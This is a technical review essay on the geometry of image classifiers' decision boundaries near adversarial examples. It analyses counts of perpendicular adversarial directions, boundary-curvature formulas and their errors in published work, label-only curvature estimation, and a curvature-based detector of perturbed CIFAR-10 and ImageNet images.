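Random noise almost never reaches the nearby boundary. This would happen if adversarial examples were isolated points, but also if they filled the whole region beyond a flat boundary, which is a large part of the input space. The successful random-subspace attacks of Godfrey and colleagues are evidence against isolated points, but a single flat boundary is enough to explain them, so they don't show how many independent directions lead to a nearby boundary.

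### Probes around adversarial examples

The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts the early view that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets with the claim of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy that they occupy contiguous stretches along the direction that FGSM uses. Warde-Farley and Goodfellow extended the search from lines to planes by mapping the labels on two-dimensional slices through an image, each containing an attack direction and a random one. Goodfellow presented the maps in a 2016 lecture, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, cite this work as evidence that adversarial examples form a dense region of at least two dimensions.

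Tabacof and Valle, in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, used Gaussian noise to test the regions around adversarial images. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: a logistic regression and a small convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat, a 2013 ImageNet network. They then made 100 noisy copies of each image at each of several noise strengths and recorded the labels. It took noise much stronger than the original perturbation to move every image out of the adversarial region. The correctly classified originals were even more stable. With OverFeat, the 100 copies of an image at a given strength nearly always all kept the label or all lost it.

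The experiment rules out isolated points but not a thin layer. OverFeat has about 146,500 input values, so noise as long as the original perturbation moves an image by only about 1/383 of that length in any one direction. If the adversarial region were a flat layer with a thickness of 1% of the perturbation's length, an image in the middle of it would still keep its label about 94% of the time when such noise was added.

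He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, searched farther from each image, recording where the label first changed and to which class. They followed 1,000 random, mutually perpendicular directions for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, and 784 directions, forwards and backwards, for a convolutional network on MNIST. When they started from an adversarial example that the Carlini-Wagner attack had placed just past the boundary, the label changed back to the original class in most directions.

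A defence called region classification exploits this by taking a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. With 100 copies, it restored the right label for 95% of these adversarial examples on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. If the boundary were flat, slightly more than half of the copies of an example just past it would fall in the wrong class, so the vote would mostly fail. The wrong class must therefore occupy less than half of the region around these examples, so the boundary curves around that class.

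A slightly longer perturbation reaches a point where the misclassification is more stable under noise. An attack designed by He and colleagues has to fool the network on 19 shifted copies of the image as well as on the image itself. Its perturbations on CIFAR-10 had an average l2 length of 0.25, compared with 0.18 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, and it cut the accuracy of region classification from 71% to 5%. The extra 0.07 is almost six times the standard deviation of the voting noise along any one direction, so the noise rarely cancels it.

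### The extent of whole class regions

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated the dimension of the entire set of inputs to which a network assigns one class with probability above 0.9. They sampled this set by starting from images of uniform random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed 0.9. Their first estimator was the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of the squared variances. It equals 1 if the samples vary along a single line, and d if they vary equally in all d directions. For a normally trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. A second estimator, based on distances to the two nearest neighbours,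 gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real images.

I would read the 3,060 with some caution. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and if a short move from a noise sample is enough to reach any class, the moved samples keep nearly all of that variation. In that case, the number shows that inputs the network confidently assigns to a class are spread throughout the input space, but the region they belong to could still be very thin at each place.

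As a simple model of such a region, Salvatore and colleagues also used a randomly placed ellipsoid and calculated its distance from a random point. The distance fell from about 22 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions to about 7 for a full-dimensional one. Real CIFAR-10 images have margins of about 0.1, so the high dimension of the regions explains only a small part of why the boundary is so close.

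### Counting perpendicular directions

If a perturbation crosses the boundary before using its full allowed length, countless slightly different ones cross it too. To avoid counting these as separate directions, researchers count only directions at right angles to one another. Many such directions can reach even a flat boundary within the allowed length.

As in the case of random noise, a perturbation of length ε along a unit vector v crosses a flat boundary at distance D if v·n is at least D/ε, where n points straight at the boundary. For k perpendicular unit vectors, the squares of their products with n add up to at most 1, by Pythagoras' theorem. If all k perturbations cross, then k × (D/ε)² is at most 1, and therefore

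k ≤ (ε/D)².

The directions reach this limit when they all make the same angle with n. Two perpendicular directions can lie at 45 degrees on either side of n, and both reach the boundary after √2 × D. Three can run along the edges of a cube whose diagonal points along n, and they reach the boundary after √3 × D. In general, k directions reach it after √k × D. With a margin of 0.1, perturbations of length 0.5 succeed in 25 perpendicular directions, so a high count may only mean that the margin is small compared with ε.

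The gradient-aligned adversarial subspace (GAAS) method of Tramèr and colleagues uses this construction, with the loss in place of the distance. If misclassification requires the loss to rise by γ, and the gradient of the loss has length g, the linear estimate of the margin is γ/g. The formula then gives (εg/γ)² directions. The paper prints the ratio upside down. Because γ is unknown, the method tries several values, tests the perturbations on the network, and keeps the set with the most successful perturbations.

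For a fully connected MNIST network and perturbations of l2 length 5, the method found an average of 44 directions per image that fooled the network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second, deeper network. For a pair of convolutional networks, it found 15 directions, of which 2 fooled both networks. These perturbations are large, since a length of 5 spread evenly over an MNIST image changes each pixel by about 46 out of 255.

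The count for the fully connected network is higher than a flat boundary at the average distance would allow. Tramèr and colleagues found that the boundary of a similar network was 1.64 away on average along the gradient, and the formula gives 9 directions for that distance. Part of the gap comes from averaging the margins before applying the formula. For example, two images with margins of 0.5 and 2.5 have an average margin of 1.5, which gives 11 directions. Applying the formula to each image separately gives 100 and 4 directions, an average of 52. The distance along a single gradient also overestimates the margin, which makes the formula's result too low.

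Tramèr and colleagues report that random perturbations of length 5 within the space that these directions span fooled the first network 99% of the time. If the boundary is roughly flat, this success rate cannot hold for all combinations of the directions, because half of them point away from the boundary. It holds for combinations with positive weights, which always reach a flat boundary if the separate directions do. The adversarial region this method finds is therefore better described as a cone than as a subspace.

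*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) calls the set of these directions a cone, and repeats the count on ImageNet with l-infinity perturbations of 4, 10 and 16 pixel-intensity levels. In a normally trained Inception v3, it reports more than 50 perpendicular directions for 30% of 500 correctly classified images. The search stopped at 100 directions per image.

### Why clipping spoils the count

Paiton and colleagues object that the directions in the MNIST count were not perpendicular when they reached the network. GAAS constructs perpendicular perturbations, but the program then clips the perturbed image to valid pixel values, which changes their directions. Suppose a two-pixel image is (0, 0.5) and the perpendicular perturbations are (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0.3). The second would make the first pixel negative, so clipping changes that perturbation to (0, 0.3), and the angle between the two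 perturbations shrinks to 45 degrees. Most pixels of an MNIST image are black, and clipping removes about half of the changes to those pixels.

Paiton and colleagues measured the angles between directions for 100 MNIST images and found no pair that was still exactly perpendicular. Tiny deviations would hardly matter, but large ones would make the count meaningless. Even a flat boundary can be reached at a distance at most 2% greater than the margin along as many linearly independent directions as there are pixels, all less than 10 degrees from the shortest route. The objection also applies to the 784 directions of He and colleagues, whose angles after clipping were much smaller than 90 degrees, but it matters less there because they used the directions to sample the surroundings, not to count dimensions.

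### Fifty directions around each CIFAR-10 image

For their own count, Paiton and colleagues used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, that all four of their networks classified correctly. The networks were a ResNet-50 from a 2019 software library and a WideResNet-70-16 from 2020, each in a normally trained and an adversarially trained version.

For each image, the search first looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. Each later step looks for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found. At every step, an optimiser minimises the sum of the perturbation's length, multiplied by an adjustable weight, and the reciprocal of the loss. Besides perpendicularity, the constraints are that the network misclassifies the perturbed image and that all pixel values stay between 0 and 1, so no clipping is needed. The search is greedy because it never revises an earlier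 direction to make room for better later ones.

Paiton and colleagues found 50 directions for each of the 100 images, then stopped to limit the computation. The table shows how close the boundary was along the first ten directions in the normally trained ResNet-50. I calculated the numbers of images from the accuracies they list for each direction and perturbation length.

| Direction | Boundary within 0.1 | Within 0.25 | Within 0.5 |
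|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 46 images | 98 | 100 |
| 2nd | 34 | 95 | 100 |
| 5th | 17 | 92 | 100 |
| 10th | 12 | 89 | 100 |

The distance grew smoothly, but more slowly than the number of directions. Most of the growth came in the first few directions. Even in the 50th direction, the perturbations for the normally trained network were hard to see. The normally trained WideResNet-70-16 gave nearly the same distances as the ResNet-50. Both are convolutional networks with residual connections, so these results are weak evidence about other designs such as transformers.

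Paiton and colleagues tested the regions between the 50 directions by drawing 100 random combinations of them per image, with positive and negative weights, and searching for the boundary along each. They repeated this for subspaces made from fewer directions. The distances mostly varied little, but in some images the boundary was much farther away between two directions. For one image, the mean distance within the 50-dimensional subspace was 0.093, close to this network's typical margin.

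These averages leave out crossings beyond the pixel limits, which account for up to 60% of the sampled directions for the normally trained network. Distant crossings are more likely than close ones to fall outside the pixel range, so leaving them out probably makes the boundary look closer and more uniform than it is. If the boundary lay mostly on one side of the image, about half of all directions would point away from it, and these could include many of the omitted directions. The measurements are therefore stronger evidence for a large cone of nearby adversarial examples than for a boundary that is close in every direction of the subspace.

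The distances along the 50 directions are upper bounds. Paiton and colleagues expect that a better search would not change their conclusions qualitatively, and the distances along the first direction agree with those from strong attacks on similar networks. They trained each CIFAR-10 network once. In their MNIST experiments, which used five runs per network, the distances differed less between runs than between images.

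The MNIST results are less striking. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of 500 test images. In the normally trained network, the first direction reached the boundary within an l2 distance of 2 for about 98% of the images, but the fifth did so for only about 15%. Paiton and colleagues attribute the difficulty of finding more directions to the many pixels that are already black or white, which leave little room for valid perturbations.

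### Fifty directions need a boundary that bends

GAAS and the greedy search count different things. GAAS finds as many mutually perpendicular directions as possible that each partly follow the shortest route to the boundary, so its count depends mainly on the margin. The greedy search takes the shortest route as its first direction, then looks only at directions perpendicular to it. If the boundary is flat, those directions all run parallel to the boundary, so the search finds exactly one direction.

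In an MNIST network with smooth units, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 1.00 orthogonal adversarial directions per image. They used the gradient and Hessian to approximate the loss around each image, found the best perturbation, and then looked for the best one orthogonal to it. The first was almost parallel to the gradient, and the second failed to fool the network.

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so an image has a possible boundary with each of nine other classes. If these boundaries are flat, each has one shortest direction to it, and the nine directions span at most nine dimensions. Each step of an exact greedy search removes at least one of these dimensions, so after at most nine steps every remaining direction is parallel to all nine boundaries. The search therefore cannot find 50 directions unless some of the boundaries bend or have kinks. Paiton and colleagues do not make this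 argument, but it follows from the design of their search.

An inexact search weakens the inference. If the first direction is 40 degrees off the shortest route, a perpendicular one can still reach a flat boundary, at 1.6 times the margin. The pixel limits can also make the search miss the shortest route. However, the inequality behind the flat-boundary count holds for any set of perpendicular directions, however they were found. If D is the margin and t is the distance at which a direction reaches the boundary, the values of (D/t)² add up to at most 1 for one flat boundary and at most 9 for nine. If all 50 directions reached one of nine flat boundaries, at least one of the distances would have to be at least √(50/9), or about 2.4, times the margin.

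Paiton and colleagues write that, throughout a large subspace, the boundary is "only marginally farther away" than at its closest point. If they mean that the distance is less than 2.4 times the margin in all 50 directions, nine flat boundaries cannot explain their finding.

For many images, the distances in the table are too similar to come from a single flat boundary. The first distance was longer than 0.1 in 54 images and the tenth was no longer than 0.25 in 89, so at least 43 images meet both conditions. In those images the tenth distance is less than 2.5 times the first, but with a single flat boundary the longest of ten distances would be at least √10 (about 3.2) times the margin. The distances could fit a single flat boundary only if the margins were off by more than a quarter.

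The boundary must also bend toward the image's side of the plane that touches it at the point nearest the image. A perturbation perpendicular to the shortest route to the boundary runs parallel to this plane and never reaches it, so it can change the label to the same rival class only if the boundary extends to the image's side. In a ReLU network, each boundary consists of flat pieces and can bend only where they meet.

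## Computing the curvature of a decision boundary

The distances along perpendicular directions suggest that the boundary bends near many images, but they don't show how sharply. At each point, a surface in 3,072 dimensions has a curvature for every direction along it, rather than the single curvature a curve has. Researchers also use the word "curvature" for several quantities that can differ a lot. On ordinary ReLU networks, the standard formula gives zero almost everywhere.

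### Slicing the boundary with a plane

The curvature of a plane curve at a point is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits the curve best there. A straight line has curvature 0, and a circle of radius 2 has curvature 0.5. At a point z on a decision boundary, the gradient ∇F(z) is perpendicular to the boundary. The plane through z that contains ∇F(z) and a unit vector v tangent to the boundary at z cuts the boundary in a curve. The curvature of this curve at z is the normal curvature in direction v.

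The second-order approximation of F gives a formula for it. Step a small distance t along v, then a distance h along the gradient's direction to get back to the boundary. The first step changes F by ½t² v·Hv, because v is perpendicular to the gradient, and the second changes it by about ‖∇F‖h. The two changes cancel if h = −t²(v·Hv)/(2‖∇F‖). Setting h equal to t²/(2R), the departure from a tangent plane used earlier for random noise, gives the curvature 1/R as

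κ(v) = −v·Hv / ‖∇F‖.

The gradient points toward the image's side of the boundary, where F is positive, so a positive κ means the boundary bends toward the image. Swapping the two classes reverses the sign. In their 2017 study of classification regions, Fawzi and colleagues write the formula without the minus sign, so readers have to check each paper's convention before comparing signs.

In the ellipse example, F = 4 − x² − 4y², and the boundary point nearest to (1, 0.2) is (1.23, 0.79). The gradient there has length 6.77, and H is diagonal with entries −2 and −8. The unit vector along the boundary is (0.93, −0.36), so v·Hv is −2.79 and the curvature is 0.41, which gives a radius of curvature of 2.4. This radius must be at least the margin, here 0.63, because if the boundary curved around the image more tightly than that, a neighbouring boundary point would be closer to the image than this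 one.

### Principal curvatures

In more than two dimensions, v can point in many directions. The first principal curvature is the largest normal curvature at z. The second is the largest among directions perpendicular to the direction of the first, and so on, giving d − 1 principal curvatures, one for each dimension of the boundary.

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, get them all at once as eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain special directions. With the sign convention above, the matrix is

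S = −P H P / ‖∇F‖, where P = I − n nᵀ and n = ∇F / ‖∇F‖.

The identity matrix I leaves every vector unchanged, and P removes a vector's component along n. One of the d eigenvalues of S is therefore zero, with eigenvector n, and is not a curvature. The other d − 1 are the principal curvatures, and their average is the mean curvature.

Eigenvalue solvers don't need all of H, only its products with chosen vectors, and two gradient computations approximate each product. Finding a few of the largest curvatures takes fairly little computation, but finding all of them at one CIFAR-10 boundary point takes about 3,072 products. Paiton and colleagues measured boundary points around 50 images for their ResNet-50s, but only 10 images for the larger WideResNet-70-16s. They also computed curvatures within a subspace, using the smaller matrix QSQᵀ, where the rows of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that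 span the subspace.

Some researchers skip the projection. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) uses the eigenvectors of H averaged over images to find directions in which the boundary is curved for many images. In the ellipse example, leaving out P gives two values, 0.30 and 1.18, instead of the single curvature 0.41. The error is usually less serious in high dimensions, because each principal curvature lies between two neighbouring eigenvalues of the unprojected matrix. Where a long run of these eigenvalues is near zero, the curvatures between them are too, but the largest eigenvalue can be far from the largest curvature.

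### Other quantities with the same name

Unlike normal curvature, the ball-based curvature that Fawzi and colleagues use in their 2016 work on semi-random noise depends on the worst point anywhere on the boundary between two classes, however far from the image. It also depends on whether a second sheet of the boundary is nearby. If a class occupies a layer of thickness 0.2 between two flat surfaces, every principal curvature is zero, but the largest ball that fits inside the layer has radius 0.1, so the ball-based curvature is 10.

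*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) uses a condition on slices through the nearest boundary point. Within a set distance of the image, the boundary in a slice must lie inside a disc of radius 1/κ. The ball sets an upper limit on the bending, while the disc guarantees that the boundary bends toward the image at least as strongly as a circle of radius 1/κ, so that a small perturbation can cross it.

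Many papers instead report the curvature of the loss, because automatic differentiation gives it easily, as Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, points out. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) uses the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian at the image. It derives upper and lower bounds on the margin that both shrink as the curvature grows, provided that the loss and its gradient stay the same. For two classes with the cross-entropy loss, the loss Hessian is

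p(1 − p) ∇F ∇Fᵀ − p H,

where p is the probability of the rival class. The first term has nothing to do with the shape of the boundary. The two-pixel linear classifier F = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 has a perfectly flat boundary, but its loss has a curvature of 6.25 there in the gradient's direction. Multiplying the logits by ten raises this to 625 and leaves the boundary where it was.

*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) uses the size of the Hessian of F near the input, without projecting it or dividing it by the gradient's length. The table gives all these quantities for the ellipse example.

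| Quantity | Where | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curvature of the boundary | nearest boundary point | 0.41 |
| 1 / radius of the smallest touching ball | whole boundary | 2 |
| Size of the Hessian of F | everywhere | 8 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian | the image | 0.66 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian | nearest boundary point | 15.1 |

### Why ReLU networks defeat the formula

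ReLU networks are continuous piecewise linear functions, as *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (2023) notes, so H is zero within each piece. H does not exist on the creases between pieces, where the gradient jumps. The curvature of the boundary is therefore zero or undefined at every point, as *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* acknowledges. A program that applies the formula exactly would report a flat boundary for every image, even if the boundary were a polygon with many short sides surrounding the image.

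The problem is harder to notice when using the Hessian of the loss, which keeps the term p(1 − p)∇F∇Fᵀ even when H is zero. Automatic differentiation therefore returns plausible numbers for a ReLU network, but with two classes these numbers depend only on the gradient and the network's confidence, not on creases.

Any nonzero curvature for a ReLU network therefore comes from smoothing over the creases, and the result depends on the scale of the smoothing. The most common method is to use finite differences, which replace the product Hv with

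[∇F(z + hv) − ∇F(z)] / h

for a small step h. Suppose the boundary is a regular polygon with 100 sides that closely follows a circle of radius 1, and the gradient has length 1 on every piece. Each side is 0.063 long, and the boundary turns by 0.063 radians at each corner. With h = 0.001, about 98% of starting points give a curvature of 0 and the rest give about 63. With h = 0.2, the step crosses three or four corners and gives 0.94 or 1.24, close to the circle's curvature of 1. With h = 3, the step overshoots the circle and gives about 0.3.

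*Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization* (2024) applies the same approximation to the loss and keeps h finite to measure curvature over a local area, not in the limit. That is sensible, but it makes h part of the definition, so a paper that omits h has not fully specified what it measured. A step comparable to the margin seems a natural choice, since bends much smaller than the margin hardly affect which perturbations succeed. A subtler problem with finite differences is that eigenvalue programs assume the approximation to Hv doubles when v doubles, which need not be true in a ReLU network.

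Smooth activation functions avoid the creases. Poole and colleagues used the tanh function in networks with random, untrained weights. For their curvature measurements, Paiton and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with ELU units, which follow an exponential curve for negative inputs, and report little effect on accuracy. They call ELU twice differentiable, although its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at zero. The formula still works almost everywhere because the bending is spread out instead of concentrated in creases.

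Curvature computed on a network with a smooth activation describes that network's boundary, which may differ from the boundary of a ReLU network of the same design. It also depends on the activation chosen. One common smooth substitute for ReLU is log(1 + exp(βu))/β, where u is the unit's input. A larger β follows ReLU more closely but makes the bends narrower and sharper, with a peak second derivative of β/4. A researcher who swaps the activation after training can therefore get almost any peak curvature by choosing β.

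Another approach locates several points on the boundary and fits a curve through them, without using derivatives. The spacing between the points plays the role of h. Sun's method, described below, works this way.

### Are the older formulas wrong?

Paiton and colleagues argue that the formulas in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis and in the work of Poole and colleagues give incorrect curvatures. Their method treats the boundary locally as the graph of a function that gives one pixel value in terms of the others, and computes the curvature of that graph. They say that projecting the Hessian is not enough, because the boundary's normal differs from that of the graph of the network's response.

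To test the formulas, they use F(x) = |x|², whose level sets are spheres. On a sphere of radius r in n dimensions, all n − 1 principal curvatures have size 1/r. The gradient is 2x, with length 2r, and the Hessian is twice the identity. With a normalized gradient, PHP/‖∇F‖ is P/r (ignoring the sign), whose eigenvalues are 1/r in the n − 1 directions along the sphere and 0 along the normal. The formula gives the correct curvatures plus an extra zero, which Poole and colleagues exclude when they count n − 1 curvatures.

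Paiton and colleagues included that zero when they averaged the error over all n eigenvalues, reasoning that each should equal 1/r. A correct result therefore has an average error of 1/(nr). All nine errors they report against Poole and colleagues equal 1/(nr).

As printed, the thesis formula is flawed because it uses P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ with a gradient that need not have length 1. On the sphere, it still gives the n − 1 curvatures correctly, but it gives (1 − 4r²)²/r instead of 0 in the normal direction. The table compares the average errors implied by the two formulas with the reported errors.

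| n | r | Normalized, calculated | Normalized, reported | Unnormalized, calculated | Unnormalized, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 72 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,592 | 150,000 |

The reported errors for the unnormalized formula are too large. Making the gradient inside P √n times too long reproduces all nine after truncation, so the test itself probably contains a mistake.

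The general argument against the projected Hessian also fails. The gradient with respect to the pixels is normal to the boundary, and the slicing argument above proves the formula for any smooth F. Paiton and colleagues derive the same expression in their appendix, −H/‖∇F‖ restricted to directions along the boundary, before moving on to graphs. If we rotate the coordinates so that the last axis points along the gradient, their formula is identical to the projected Hessian.

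Their printed formula for the graph's second derivatives without that rotation has an error. In the entry for row i and column j, one term uses the mixed derivative for pixel j instead of pixel i, so the matrix is not symmetric, as it must be. Testing on the sphere cannot expose the error, because the sphere's mixed derivatives are zero. The error may be only in the text, not in their code.

One extra zero among 3,072 eigenvalues changes a mean curvature by about 0.03%, so the sphere test is no reason to discard older results. The 2017 paper by Fawzi and colleagues also gives the unnormalized P but calls it the projection onto the tangent space, which is true only for a gradient of length 1. Poole and colleagues use the same notation and state that the gradient in it stands for the unit normal, so the 2017 paper may be using the same shorthand.

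Inspecting the original code would show whether it used an unnormalized gradient. A gradient of length 5 would multiply the Hessian's entry along the normal by 576, and could also distort the other eigenvalues wherever the Hessian mixes the normal with directions along the boundary. The choice of h is a more likely source of error in older measurements on ReLU networks.

### Estimating curvature from labels alone

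Sun's dynamic curvature estimation needs neither gradients nor logits, only the label that the network predicts for each input. It builds on CGBA, an attack that works under the same restriction. Each iteration starts from an image and a point already on the boundary, and proceeds as follows:

1. Add small random perturbations to the boundary point and look up the labels. Average the perturbations, with a plus sign for those that give an adversarial label and a minus sign for the others. The average points roughly along the boundary's normal.
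2. Take the plane through the image, the boundary point and this estimated normal.
3. Draw a semicircle in the plane whose diameter runs from the image to the boundary point, and search along it for a second boundary point. If the boundary in the plane were straight, this second point would be the closest one to the image.
4. Consider all circles through the two boundary points, and find the point on each that is closest to the image. These closest points form a curve. A search along it finds where the label changes, which picks out one circle, and the curvature estimate is 1 divided by its radius.

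The method measures lengths in units of the current distance between the image and the boundary point. Suppose the second point lies 30 degrees from the first, as seen from the image, and the search in step 4 stops at 25 degrees. The circle's radius is then twice that distance, so the estimate is 0.5. If that distance is 4, the actual curvature is 0.125. Comparing networks at equal distances is fair, but the estimate doubles when the distance doubles, even if the actual curvature stays the same.

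The estimate also has no sign. The search in step 4 covers only angles between the two boundary points, and the image lies outside every circle in this range, so the circles all curve around the rival class. If the boundary bends toward the image instead, the search should end at the second point and give a curvature near zero.

On CIFAR-10, Sun ran 20 iterations for ordinary networks and 30 for robust ones; on ImageNet, the numbers were 40 and 60. An attack based on the same steps ran for 15 iterations on ImageNet, with results listed for up to 1,000 label queries. A full curvature run therefore probably takes between one thousand and several thousand queries per pair of images, where one image supplies the starting point and the other the target class. That is a small number for an outsider who can only query the network, but the run gives one curvature value per plane, not a set of principal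 curvatures.

The plane itself is uncertain. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Sun compared the estimated normal with a more careful estimate within the plane and found an error of 48 degrees with an initial setting of 10 queries and 38 degrees with 40. More queries also lowered the average logarithm of the curvature at distances between 1 and 2, from 1.79 to 1.49, with a standard deviation of about 1. In the main results, the value for an ordinary WRN-28-10 in the same distance range is −0.63. If the logarithms are natural, that is about an eighth of the curvature corresponding to 1.49, so the absolute values seem to depend heavily on the settings. Sun also discards estimates above 1,000 as unreliable.

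The comparison between networks is more convincing. At every distance, the ordinary networks had a higher average curvature than the adversarially trained and certified networks of the same design. For ResNet-50s on ImageNet at distances between 30 and 40, the average logarithm of the curvature was 3.24 for the ordinary network and between 0.17 and 0.80 for three adversarially trained ones. The order is less regular among the robust networks, and the most robust CIFAR-10 network was not the flattest.

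These distances are far larger than the typical margins of ordinary networks, which are about 0.1. Sun's main comparisons cover distances of 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10 and 30 to 80 on ImageNet, along the boundary with a chosen target class. When any wrong class counted, the estimated curvature was lower at every distance compared. The estimates therefore apply to the part of the boundary that a label-only attacker crosses on the way to the image, and can't be used as the curvature at the nearest boundary point.

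## Where the boundary is flat and where it curves

At the point nearest to an image, the decision boundary of a normally trained network is almost flat in nearly every direction and clearly curved in a few. Fawzi and colleagues found this in 2017 for two small CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN. They moved each of 1,000 random validation images to its nearest boundary point, x + r*(x), and computed the principal curvatures there. Most were close to zero, and the rest were both positive and negative, skewed toward negative.

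Flatness in most directions could not be assumed in advance, since Poole and colleagues had shown that the largest principal curvatures of networks with random weights grow exponentially with depth. This flatness also helps explain why the √d law for random noise works so well. The curvature along a random direction is a weighted average of the principal curvatures, and on CIFAR-10 each weight averages 1/3,071. If one principal curvature is 10 and the rest are zero, the curvature along a random direction therefore averages only about 0.003.

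The contrast between flat and curved directions is more reliable than the sizes of the curvatures. According to Paiton and colleagues, this line of work approximated second derivatives using finite differences, and the 2017 paper gives no step size.

### More bending near adversarial points

Paiton and colleagues measured boundary curvature in larger CIFAR-10 networks in 2026. For a normally trained ResNet-50, they compared boundary points between two test images with boundary points between a test image and an adversarial example. The mean curvature was larger in magnitude near the adversarial examples. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures.

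They also measured curvature within subspaces. The curvatures were more extreme in subspaces that an attack had selected than in random ones. This would be expected if only a few directions were strongly curved, because a random subspace mostly misses them. Results for the WideResNet-70-16 were similar, though they covered only ten images and eight-dimensional subspaces.

Curvatures on MNIST were lower overall, but this does not make the MNIST boundary flatter in a way that matters to an attacker. Curvature has units of 1/length, so enlarging a boundary tenfold divides its curvature by ten, and MNIST margins are roughly ten times as large as CIFAR-10 margins. Multiplying each curvature by the margin would give a fairer comparison.

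### Which way the boundary bends

In the convention used so far, positive curvature means that the boundary wraps around the image like the inside of a bowl. Negative curvature means that the rival class bulges toward the image and the boundary curves away on either side. Paiton and colleagues use the same convention and report that the mean curvature near images tends to be negative in normally trained networks.

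In 2017, Fawzi and colleagues wrote that the average curvature near natural images is negative, but their table lists it as positive for 97% of images with LeNet and 94% with NiN. Their formula has no minus sign, so the sign of the curvature depends on which class's score comes first in F, and they do not fix the order. Their detection algorithm, described below, subtracts the score of the image's class from the rival's and treats negative values as normal. With that order, the negative sign is right and the rival class bulges toward the image, so the two studies agree. The table probably uses the opposite order.

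Some of this lean follows from choosing the nearest boundary point. As in the ellipse example, the boundary there cannot wrap around the image more tightly than a circle whose radius is the margin D. This limits positive curvatures to at most 1/D, which is 10 for a margin of 0.1, but does not limit negative curvatures.

This selection effect occurs even far from the limit. Suppose the boundary is a wavy horizontal line that bends up as often as it bends down. For an image below the line, the nearest point is usually close to the bottom of a wave, where the line curves up and away from the image. For an image above it, the nearest point is usually close to the top of a wave, where the line curves down and away. The measured curvature is therefore usually negative for images on both sides. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the measured asymmetry this effect accounts for. One could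 check by measuring the signed curvature at boundary points chosen without regard to distance. The smaller mean curvatures found between pairs of test images fit this explanation.

The negative mean curvature seems to conflict with the finding that the boundary is close to the image in 50 perpendicular directions, since a boundary that only bends away from the image would never cross the later directions. Two facts could reconcile these findings. A few curvatures can be positive even when the mean is negative. Curvature also describes the boundary only very close to one point, whereas a perpendicular perturbation reaches the boundary at least one margin away from that point, where the boundary may have turned or may be the boundary with another class.

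### Detecting adversarial images from the sign

Fawzi and colleagues used the asymmetry in the boundary's curvature to detect perturbed images. When an attack moves an image just across the boundary, the curvature measured from the image changes sign, because the image is now on the other side of the same surface. On CIFAR-10, the sign was reversed for 96% of the perturbed images for LeNet and 93% for NiN.

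Computing all the principal curvatures of an ImageNet network would take far too long, so the detector estimates only their average. It draws random directions v, computes the curvature along each, and averages over the directions and over all rival classes. It also saves time by computing the derivatives at the image itself, assuming that the boundary is near. If the average exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the image as perturbed and returns the class with the highest positive curvature as the original label. (The printed algorithm marks the image as unperturbed in both cases, which must be a slip.)

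With the best threshold, the detector was more than 95% accurate for GoogLeNet against DeepFool perturbations on ImageNet. With the threshold at zero, it recovered the original label for 92% of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19. The detector needs no training on adversarial examples.

The detector's weakness is that it relies on adversarial images being just past the boundary. DeepFool overshoots by only 2%, so a perturbed image is roughly a fiftieth as far from the boundary as the original, and the limit on positive curvature is about 50 times higher. When Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the perturbations by 2 and by 5, detection got worse. They suggested combining their method with detectors that work better on larger perturbations. They did not test it against an attacker who knows about the detector. Region classification, which also relied on adversarial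 images being close to the boundary, failed against an attack with only slightly longer perturbations, and this detector probably has the same problem. The abstract of the published version, *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018), still describes the approach as very effective for small perturbations.

### Curved directions that many images share

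The boundary curves in largely the same directions near different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions at the boundary points of 100 training images and extracted the shared ones. They then measured the curvature along these directions near 1,000 validation images. For LeNet on CIFAR-10, the boundary was much more curved along the first of these directions than along random ones. The directions look like small patches of stripes when displayed as pictures.

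They next measured how much of various perturbations lies in S, the subspace spanned by the first 200 shared directions. The table gives the length of each perturbation's projection onto S as a fraction of the perturbation's length.

| Perturbation | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Small shift of the image | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Adversarial (DeepFool) | 0.64 | 0.60 |

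The value for random perturbations matches what chance would give, √(200/3,072) ≈ 0.255. Squared lengths add up across perpendicular directions, so they are easier to read as shares. By that measure, the subspace has 6.5% of the dimensions but contains about 41% of an adversarial perturbation for LeNet and 36% for NiN. These shares are about six times what chance would give, but more than half of the perturbation lies outside the subspace.

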